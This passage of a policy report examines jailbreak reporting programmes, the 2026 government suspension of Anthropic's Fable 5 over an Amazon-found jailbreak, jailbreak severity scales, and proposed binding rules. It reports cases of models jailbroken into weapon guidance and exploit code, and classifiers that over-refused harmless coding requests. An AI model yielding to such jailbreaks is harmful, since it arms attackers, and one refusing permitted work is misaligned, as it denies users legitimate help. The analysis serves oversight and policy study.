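In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One email can't show how the company treats reports in general, but a report this serious clearly deserved an answer.

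Meta's case is less clear, because the Future of Life Institute says the company offers bounties that cover catastrophic risks. The two accounts may refer to different programmes or use different definitions of a qualifying flaw.

Google and Meta signed the 2023 commitments, which included encouraging outsiders to find and report weaknesses. A company can satisfy much of that wording by paying for reports of ordinary security bugs, such as a way into other users' accounts, while excluding jailbreaks. Google says it excludes them because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks with a few examples.

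### Secrecy and self-grading

Researchers who join the bounty programmes must keep their findings confidential. Anthropic's terms forbid them to disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without its express consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Barton-Cooper and Gleave read these terms as preventing researchers from warning governments or other developers. If someone finds a jailbreak that works on both companies' models and reports it to Anthropic, it is unclear whether they may then tell OpenAI.

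Developers have a serious reason to keep a jailbreak secret until they fix it, because criminals could use it. There is also a case for keeping the exact prompts secret after the fix, since they may still work on another company's model. But neither reason justifies hiding that the jailbreak existed, how serious it was or how long the fix took. In traditional software security, researchers have long warned affected companies privately, giving them a few months to fix a flaw before publishing it.

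The developer also decides how serious each reported flaw is, usually by unpublished rules. Companies like to announce that their models withstood expert attacks, so they have an incentive to rate a successful attack as minor. Gleave says that developers dispute severity, set their own repair deadlines and don't guarantee that they will act, even with FAR.AI, which has ties to them. He and Barton-Cooper find jailbreaks professionally, so they would benefit from the recognition they want researchers to receive. Their quotations from the bounty terms are stronger evidence than their view of the companies' motives.

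### When a record becomes a liability

Fear of lawsuits might explain some of the silence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning by legal scholars that a developer may avoid documenting its model's risks because the documents could later help victims prove negligence. To take invented numbers, if an unfixed jailbreak has a 1% chance of leading to a $500 million lawsuit, its expected cost is $5 million.

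| What the company does | Chance of a lawsuit | Chance of losing it | Cost of the fix | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reads the report | 1% | 20% | None | $1 million |
| Reads it but can't fix the flaw | 1% | 60% | None | $3 million |
| Reads it and fixes the flaw | 0.2% | 40% | $100,000 | $500,000 |

Reading reports saves this company money only if it can fix more than 80% of the flaws they describe. Liability therefore encourages a company to deal with flaws it knows how to fix, but discourages it from looking for flaws it may be unable to fix. Universal jailbreaks could easily be flaws it can't fix, because developers have never managed to eliminate them.

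The theory is weakened by the fact that the researcher keeps a copy of the report, so a company that ignored a detailed warning might look worse in court than one that tried and failed to act on it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave show that OpenAI cares about liability, since it testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support after a public backlash. But they do not identify a company that ignored a report for legal reasons, and having too few staff to read reports would explain xAI's silence just as well.

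### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading rules, and let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. Confidentiality agreements would still keep prompts and dangerous answers secret but allow warnings to governments and other affected companies.

They would later hand most of this work to an independent clearing house. A researcher would pass an identity check and submit a jailbreak once. The clearing house would grade it by a common standard, with help from outside specialists, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, it would credit the researcher, pay a bounty from a fund the developers finance, and publish the number and severity of each model's jailbreaks and how long they took to fix.

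The model for this work is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the Center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage, and developers can ignore the reports.

A clearing house would face two problems that are less serious for ordinary software. Its collection of working jailbreaks would attract thieves, and developers may never be able to fix some jailbreaks completely, so an embargo that ends on a fixed date could expose a weakness that still exists. Publishing statistics without the prompts would avoid most of that danger and would let outsiders compare developers without relying on the developers' own grades.

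### Why some promises survive

Companies abandoned their pause pledges because pausing could have set them back. Anthropic, for example, could have lost its place among the leading developers. That doesn't explain why several of its competitors still don't offer a suitable channel for reporting jailbreaks, since paying someone to read the reports costs very little.

Commercial benefit explains more of the record. Companies readily publish what their models can do and hold back models that disobey customers. But Anthropic gave up immediate sales of Mythos, and OpenAI made GPT-6.2 worse at work that customers would have paid for. Public attention may have encouraged both decisions, since the launch of a leading model is far more visible than an unanswered email. Yet Anthropic publicly dropped its pause pledge even though it was one of the best-known promises in the industry.

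The best evidence that outside pressure influences firms comes from Anthropic's two reporting channels. The company set up an open channel for hacking after the government forced Fable 5 offline over an alleged hacking jailbreak, but kept its channel for biological and similar weapons closed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to pressure. They may be right, but there is also a safety reason for more secrecy in biology, where defences take longer to build.

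These are fewer than ten cases, most of them from 2026 and from two companies. That is too few to show whether cost, commercial benefit, visibility or outside pressure matters most, because these four factors can combine in sixteen ways even if each is only present or absent. The sample is also biased, because companies announce their sacrifices but have little reason to announce that they have loosened a safeguard.

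The cases support only the conclusion that Anthropic and OpenAI will both delay a release by about two months, and turn away some security customers, to make it safer. Neither has yet had to decide whether to keep a safeguard when doing so would mean losing its lead for a year to a competitor without one. The pause pledges were meant to settle that kind of choice in advance.

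## Can governments judge safeguards better? The suspension of Claude Fable 5

If companies give up safeguards that cost them too much, a government could make the decision instead. The US government did so on 12 June 2026, when it put Anthropic's Fable 5 under export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The model had been on sale for three days when officials learned of a jailbreak. Anthropic thought it was trivial, and there was no accepted scale of severity for deciding who was right.

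### Three days from launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected partners on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, its own staff, the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

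Researchers at Amazon then got past the safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The most detailed public description comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. Anthropic gave her the report to get her opinion, and she says it did not pay her. Willison quotes her account in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*. In her account, the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model helped them find and repair bugs, but they needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris thought this was "the model working as intended".

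Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) traces the government's action to Amazon's warning. An official said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the administration spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. Both accounts could be true if there were several calls, but they differ on how much chance Anthropic had to respond.

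The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether in the United States or abroad. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison was running a program that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, and it stopped getting answers at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the order arrived.

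Export controls are an odd remedy for a jailbreak. The order's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 but cut off a French hospital. The order stopped misuse by Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones, so it suspended the model for everyone.

The order fits another reported concern better. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connects it to suspicions that a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which group, how it got in, or how the White House found out. Repairing Fable 5's safeguards would not have addressed that access. Yet officials publicly said they would lift the order only if the safeguards were repaired. Either the suspected Chinese access mattered less than the press reports suggest, or it was a reason officials preferred not to discuss.

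### How dangerous was the bypass?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's side in a post on X the next day. He said that the government asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Semafor reports that Sacks also said Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as not a serious risk.

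Sacks mainly objected that Anthropic should have to fix any vulnerability, "big or small". According to a blog's copy of his post, *Anthropic 13 June 2026* (2026), he reasoned that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon, asked the government to regulate it, and championed the guardrails on Fable 5. His point is fair, because Anthropic had justified selling Fable 5 to the public by saying that its safeguards kept Mythos's hacking abilities out of reach. Officials who believed this had good reason to worry about a hole in those safeguards, and they could not know how large it was when they first heard of it.

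Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed nothing dangerous. It said on 12 June that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. By 30 June it had tested this more widely, and it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. It also reported that eight models, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them.

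The comparison is good evidence about the flaws in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the bypass, because less capable models are most likely to find flaws that are known or planted. A more demanding test would have used the same bypass on code containing flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. If Fable 5 had found those too, the bypass would have been serious, regardless of what Amazon's researchers tried. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but it does not describe a test of this kind.

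Anthropic also objected to the standard that the order implied. It argued that developers could hardly release new models if governments recalled a model for every narrow jailbreak. AISI's results support this argument. By December 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a government that applied the rule consistently would have had to withdraw all of them.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute because the government never published the Amazon report, its own assessment of the danger, its evidence of Chinese access, or the standard Fable 5 had to meet to return. The government may have had good reasons to keep its intelligence sources and the details of the jailbreak secret. But it could have said how serious it thought the jailbreak was, and what would count as fixing it, without revealing either.

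Officials published no technical test that would rule out less technical explanations. Willison quotes a later Axios report in which someone familiar with the administration's thinking said that the outcome might depend on Anthropic's attitude, and that officials wanted to reach a point where "everyone feels safe, secure and happy". This single anonymous remark is weak evidence of policy.

### What Anthropic had to do

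Anthropic officials met the administration online every day after the order, according to a source close to Anthropic cited in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers in the rest may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

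That percentage covers one technique. Attackers usually vary a technique once it stops working, and Anthropic gives no figure for how many variations the classifier would catch. The company also reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that judgment applied to the old safeguards too, it seems hard to reconcile with withdrawing the model.

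The repair made Fable 5 more likely to block harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about excessive restrictions. Moussouris argued that nobody could remove the ability Amazon had found without making the model worse at fixing bugs and checking the fixes.

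On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the export controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, Anthropic would no longer need an export licence, and in exchange it agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

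Anthropic's own list of commitments goes further, promising selected agencies early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and an advance look at its reports on misuse. Some of these promises continued earlier work. Most had little to do with repairing one bypass, so it is unclear whether the repair alone satisfied the government or Anthropic also had to agree to closer cooperation to end the suspension.

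### The safety margin in practice

Anthropic called the bypass minor because of where it fell in Fable 5's safety margin. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier scores the danger of every request from 0 to 100. Harmless requests score below 40, ambiguous ones between 40 and 70, and clearly harmful ones above 70. A developer using an ordinary margin blocks everything from 30 upwards, while one using a wide margin like Fable 5's blocks everything from 15 upwards.

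Now suppose that someone finds a jailbreak that makes every request look 20 points safer than it is:

| | Ordinary margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Requests the classifier normally blocks | 30 and above | 15 and above |
| Requests that get through with the jailbreak | Below 50, including some ambiguous ones | Below 35, all harmless |
| Reduction needed to get a clearly harmful request through | More than 40 points | More than 55 points |

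The wide margin gives the developer room for error. A jailbreak that unlocks some ambiguous requests on the less cautious model unlocks only harmless ones on the more cautious one. But the more cautious model also refuses honest users whose requests fall between 15 and 30.

Real jailbreaks lower some scores more than others. On this scale, a minor jailbreak lowers scores just enough to reach the margin, a narrow harmful one lowers them a great deal for a single dangerous task, and a universal one lowers them a great deal for a whole class of tasks. On 30 June, Anthropic classified every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor and said that nobody had found a universal one.

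A wide margin also makes jailbreaks look more common. Amazon's finding counted as a bypass only because Anthropic had chosen to block that kind of work. GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, so the same result on that model would have been ordinary use. If a government treats every bypass as a failure, however small, a company can avoid some failures by blocking less. Sacks's rule could therefore reward less cautious developers unless officials also look at what each bypass lets users do.

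### Scoring a jailbreak

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it complained that there was no agreed standard for when governments should act on a jailbreak or which jailbreaks developers should fix first. Ordinary software has the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which rates the severity of security flaws. Anthropic was developing a similar system for jailbreaks that help with hacking, with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and published a draft in early July.

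The draft rates jailbreaks from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), where CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score four axes, and Anthropic describes the two ends of each:

| Axis | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 if the attacker could already do as much with existing tools | 4 if the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused |
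| Breadth | 0 if the technique works on only one vulnerability | Full score if it works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Low if the attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | High if the model does most of the work on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | 0 if finding it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Full score if it is public or very easy to find |

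Capability gain concerns knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak might take a specialist in language models days to operate and still produce an exploit that few hackers could write. Capability gain falls if many of the model's answers are wrong, because the attacker then needs the expertise to pick out the correct ones.

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even if it is public and works on every target. Otherwise reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a dangerous flaw in widely used software, if the developer can't fix the jailbreak soon, or if it becomes worse when combined with another jailbreak.

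In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the zero rule gives a rating of CJS-0 to a jailbreak that leads a model to the flaw today. The same jailbreak would have received a much more serious rating in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two other examples at opposite ends of the scale. A prompt anyone can find online that switches off a model's caution across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4, while a jailbreak that produces a standard database attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

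### The industry's version

The Frontier Model Forum's version 1.0, published in November 2026, uses almost the same four questions but scores each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. Reviewers combine the two into a final rating from low to critical. Tom's Hardware gives the meaning of the lowest and highest scores:

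| Question | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models or tools | As capable in attacks as a model with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and can't be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
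| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Suppose a jailbreak gets a model to flood a website with traffic until the site stops working. Criminals can already buy this service, so the capability gain is zero unless the model can run a better attack than the ones on sale.

The two scales treat small capability gains differently. In Anthropic's draft, capability gain overrides the other three scores only when it is zero, so a jailbreak that adds a little capability can still rate higher if it is broad, easy to use and public. In the Forum's version, capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rating, so the other scores should matter less. To define the highest score, Anthropic compares the jailbroken model's output with an expert's work, while the Forum compares the jailbroken model with an unprotected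 one. A jailbreak that fully unlocks a mediocre model might therefore score higher under the Forum's system, if the model still offers something that existing tools do not.

The Forum's version is still open for comment. It covers only cybersecurity safeguards, as Kumari notes in *Explained*. Anthropic's draft has the same limit, so neither scale would help a government decide how to respond to a jailbreak that got a model to give advice on making a pathogen.

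### Scoring the June bypass

By Anthropic's account, the June bypass would score CJS-0 under the company's July draft because other models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit demonstration. The capability gain was therefore zero, which ends the scoring.

The other axes would have been less favourable, but they don't affect the rating once capability gain is zero. The bypass worked on several flaws, so its breadth was above zero. The manual steps would lower its score for ease of weaponization. Discoverability is harder to judge. Amazon's private report of the technique points to a low score, but the result was close enough to everyday repair work that others might have found it by accident.

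The rating therefore depends on whether the comparison with weaker models was adequate. If the same bypass could have led Fable 5 to flaws that no other model can find, capability gain might have scored 3 or 4. The other three scores would then have counted too, and the jailbreak could have moved from the bottom of the scale to near the top. Anthropic and the government both had reason to test this, but neither has published results from such a test.

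Anthropic also helped write the scale on which its own case scores zero, and published it about three weeks after the order. The company had an obvious interest in a rule that would have supported its side in June. That alone doesn't make the zero rule wrong. Developers and governments already judged models by how much they add to existing tools, and Amazon, which had reported the bypass, was one of the partners. The Forum's similar rule adds little independent support, since Anthropic is a founding member. Tom's Hardware found the two documents strikingly alike but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the Forum's.

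Who applies the scale may matter more than who wrote it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that developers already dispute severity with outside testers. If the developer alone measures capability gain, it can understate the gain by choosing easy flaws for the comparison or by counting obscure tools among the existing ones. Government testers could avoid this by running the comparison themselves, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation presumably could have done in June.

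Even a perfectly measured score would not have settled whether officials should withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's plan links the most severe jailbreaks to an immediate response by the developer, but it sets no level at which a government should take a model offline. Sacks could have accepted a rating of CJS-0 and still insisted that Anthropic fix the bypass. The dispute would then have been over how quickly the company had to act, which is a poor reason to shut down a model for hundreds of millions of users.

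### Fast action without a published standard

The case undermines the argument that governments are too slow to deal with safeguards. Writing a law takes years, but officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models the same day they demanded it. They also got a repair that, by Sacks's account, Amodei had refused to make. Critics of company discretion can fairly say that, without government intervention, Anthropic would have decided for itself whether a danger to the public was serious.

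Acting before all the facts are in can also make sense. Suppose, with invented figures, that a shutdown costs users $20 million a day, and that a serious jailbreak would cause $500 million of damage a day. If π is the probability that the jailbreak is serious, a shutdown is worthwhile as long as:

π × $500 million > $20 million

The probability therefore has to be above 4%. If officials put it at 10% on the first evening, they were right to act, because waiting would have caused an expected $50 million of damage a day. If tests then lowered their estimate to 1%, keeping the model offline would have cost users $20 million a day to prevent an expected $5 million of damage. An order that was reasonable on 12 June could easily have stopped being reasonable a week later.

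Anthropic said on the first day that GPT-5.5 could do the same things as the jailbroken Fable 5. Government specialists could probably have checked this within days, but the controls stayed in place for 18 days. The government may have used the rest of the time to investigate Chinese access, test the new classifier or negotiate the wider commitments. It published no reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay improved safety.

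The order also hurt defenders directly. Amazon's report was about the public model's safeguards, but the order covered Mythos 5 too, so partners using it for defensive work lost access for at least two weeks. In the earlier example, defenders with the best model repair half of the remaining flaws every three months. If 1,000 flaws remain, a two-week stoppage leaves about 100 unrepaired that they would have fixed in that time. The new classifier then interrupted ordinary programmers more often until Anthropic loosened its rules in September. Security professionals who think guardrails mainly burden defenders can therefore blame the government as well as the company.

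In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic agreed that the government should have the power to stop a release, provided that officials use it through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company later asked for strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers.

A government cannot easily treat developers equally unless it publishes how serious a jailbreak must be before it steps in. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, which looks worse than the narrow bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension. The US government had asked for time to assess GPT-5.6, and OpenAI began with a limited release. There may have been good reasons to treat the two companies differently, but other developers could not have learned from either case what would lead the government to intervene.

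## What could binding rules add?

A binding rule could make clear to developers in advance what the government requires, but its effect would depend on the requirement. A law can require a company to publish a safety policy, admit outside auditors, build safeguards of a minimum strength, or get approval before releasing a model. It can also let the company choose its own safeguards and hold it liable for any harm.

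Most of the measures adopted by December 2026 prescribe a procedure but let companies decide how strong their safeguards should be. *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a survey of the American rules by the lawyer Tam, describes the federal approach as largely voluntary and the states' approach as more concrete.

| Measure | Binding? | What it provides for | Does it set a strength of safeguard? |
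|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | No | Government access to new models for up to 30 days before release | None that the public can see |
| White House accord, September 2026 | No | Monitoring, internal checks and an outside auditor or evaluator | No |
| California SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | A published safety framework and reports of critical incidents | No |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in 2026 | A system of independent assessors and a state register of auditors | No |
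| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Published safety policies and incident reports | No |
| Illinois audit law | Audits from 2028 | A yearly independent compliance audit | No |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports | Only in general terms |

The EU comes closest to setting how strong safeguards must be, because it requires companies to reduce serious risks as well as describe them. However, each company still largely decides how far to reduce those risks.

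### Publishing a safety policy

A duty to publish requires large developers to have a policy and prevents them from dropping it unnoticed. It also lets outsiders compare versions, as the Future of Life Institute did when it showed that several companies had weakened their pledges to pause. Enforcing the duty takes little technical skill, since any official can check whether a company has published a document.

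The duty could backfire if companies respond by promising less, especially in California, where large developers must also keep to what they publish.

Officials would learn more from incident reports about how safeguards work in practice. Experts advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, want to cut the time allowed for reporting a critical incident from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The shorter deadline would help most with a jailbreak that works on several companies' models, but only if the law counts a serious jailbreak as an incident before anyone uses it to cause harm.

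### Outside audits

Audits address the problem of companies grading their own work. They need skilled, independent auditors with access to the same information as the company's staff and a standard to judge it by.

California is trying to increase the supply of such auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Independence is hard to secure while developers choose their own auditors. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies so that the companies keep working with them. Newsom's experts suggest that the state license auditors and consider assigning them to companies.

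Voluntary access for outside evaluators can also fall short. In September Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI, and in November the company named four organisations whose staff it would embed as assessors. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts assessors from Apollo Research, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. A law could guarantee the access that OpenAI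 now grants voluntarily.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, proposes using federal examiners instead of hired auditors. The examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models and review safeguards during development, much as federal staff oversee big banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, but no say over content moderation or business decisions. Because the government would pay them, they wouldn't depend on developers for business, but government salaries would make them hard to recruit.

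Audits also need penalties. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to undergo audits by licensed organisations and would fine them $1 million per violation, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That is about 16 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Suppose a company saves $20 million a year by leaving out a safeguard that the law requires. It has a financial reason to comply only if:

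chance of being caught × penalty > $20 million

A single $1 million fine fails this test even if auditors are certain to catch the company, while a $100 million penalty passes if they catch more than one offender in five. Regulators might count each day or each model as a separate violation, which would increase the total fine under the draft. Some customers would also avoid a company that had broken the law.

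Even a well-designed audit may check only whether a company follows its own policy, so a company whose policy sets a low standard can still pass.

### A minimum strength of safeguard

Only a minimum standard would directly strengthen the safeguards on the least protected models, which matter most to an attacker who can choose between companies. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups sent Senate leaders a letter in September asking them to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. FAR.AI, which has proposed a minimal standard of its own, also signed the letter.

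The November framework would create a hazard scale like those for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Federal standards, energy, defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, then list the safeguards each level requires. They would have six months to publish the scale, which looks optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned in June that there were not yet any methods for severe-risk evaluations or a body of certified assessors, and that the work would probably take several years.

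A test of jailbreak resistance could come sooner, though it would be crude. Suppose the law requires that expert testers search for a universal jailbreak for h hours and fail to find one. If finding one takes them T hours on average, and they are equally likely to succeed in any hour of searching, the chance that the model passes is exp(−h/T). The times below are like those in published tests, but those tests used different methods, so the table shows only how such a rule would behave:

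| Average time to find a universal jailbreak | Chance of passing a 10-hour test | Chance of passing a 40-hour test |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Practically none | Practically none |
| 5 hours | 14% | 0.03% |
| 27 hours | 69% | 23% |
| 100 hours | 90% | 67% |

Either test would reliably catch a model that experts can break in half an hour, but neither can distinguish good safeguards from very good ones. A third of models that take an average of 100 hours to break would fail the 40-hour test by chance. A legal minimum is therefore better for catching gross negligence than for making fine distinctions between safeguards.

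The result also depends on who does the testing. If less skilled testers took five times as long, a model that experts beat in 5 hours on average would pass the 10-hour test 67% of the time instead of 14%. If a company could submit the same model to three separate teams and keep the best result, its chance of passing with a 5-hour safeguard would rise from 14% to about 35%. To prevent this, the law would have to require real changes before a second attempt.

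A model can pass a safety test by refusing more requests, so regulators would also have to limit how often it refuses harmless requests from defenders. Companies now decide for themselves how many such refusals are too many.

### Approval before release

Approval is the only one of these options that lets officials stop a dangerous model before anyone can use it. This matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw them after release. Approval requires a reliable test, staff to carry it out, and the legal power to block a release.

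The executive order of 2 June gives the government a chance to examine models but does not give it that power. It explicitly rules out mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) had to design the review process, which officials finished by the beginning of August and have kept confidential. Neither officials nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. Altman said OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive".

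Secrecy has some justification. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the review mainly gives the government an early look at new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. Publishing the test questions would also help developers prepare for the test and might help attackers. But Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that outsiders can't judge the quality or relevance of tests they can't see. Civil-society groups have asked for the framework in a letter, and one has sued for it under freedom-of-information law, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

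De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests a compromise that export controls have used for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance at which its rules applied, so companies knew their obligations, but it kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the hacking abilities that would trigger a review and keep the tests secret. De Mooy thinks that without published thresholds and deadlines, decisions rest on relationships and too often on politics. The June suspension shows why companies might worry about this, although officials used a different legal power.

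The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to finish its review, or 60 with an extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release.

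If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but it makes the safeguard depend on the agency's staffing. Suppose the NSA has two teams that each take 30 days to review a model. Together they could review about 24 a year. The bill also covers models that return after substantial changes. If developers submitted 40 models in a year, including these, about 16 would go unreviewed. Extensions would make the backlog worse.

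Reviews also delay defenders. The executive order lets the government have a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, so even vetted security teams may have to wait. A better rule would let some of them use it during the review, as long as officials had first checked that the model was hard to steal.

Two leading developers now accept, in principle, government approval of models before release. OpenAI asked Congress to require models to pass evaluations before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed independent tests, with government authority to block unsafe models (Common Dreams, 2026, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Both companies already work with government testers, so they would find such a system easier to adapt to than a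 newcomer would.

### Liability afterwards

Liability needs no agreed test before a release, but it works only if courts can tell whether a developer took reasonable care.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is testing how far existing law reaches. In November he sued OpenAI, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The case concerns attacks by OpenAI's own agents. A victim of misuse would find it harder to win such a suit, because OpenAI could blame the criminal who instructed the model.

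The November framework's liability proposal covers only AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions, a narrower scope than the framework's phrase "real consequences" suggests. Existing protections for defence contractors can shield companies from claims over this work. Under the proposal, companies that knowingly hide serious risks, recklessly ignore warnings or misrepresent their systems could have to pay for the resulting harm. It would not help a hospital attacked by someone using a public chatbot.

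The hazard scale might help the hospital more. According to the framework, courts struggle to decide liability when no common standard exists. If the government published the safeguards it expects at each level, a victim could show that a developer had left one out. A minimum standard could therefore strengthen liability even if regulators rarely enforced it.

### What other industries suggest

Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared similar options for the research organisation RAND. They studied seven American systems of security rules, including those for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records and payment cards, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity. They then rated four approaches:

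| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation of developers who sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and they mainly concern how developers protect their systems from theft and tampering. A company can lock away a model's parameters without annoying customers, and inspectors can check its protections against long-established computer security standards. A misuse filter, by contrast, has to stop a few attackers while letting millions of honest users through, and there is no comparable standard for that. Government enforcement would therefore probably achieve less against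 misuse than the "high" in the table suggests.

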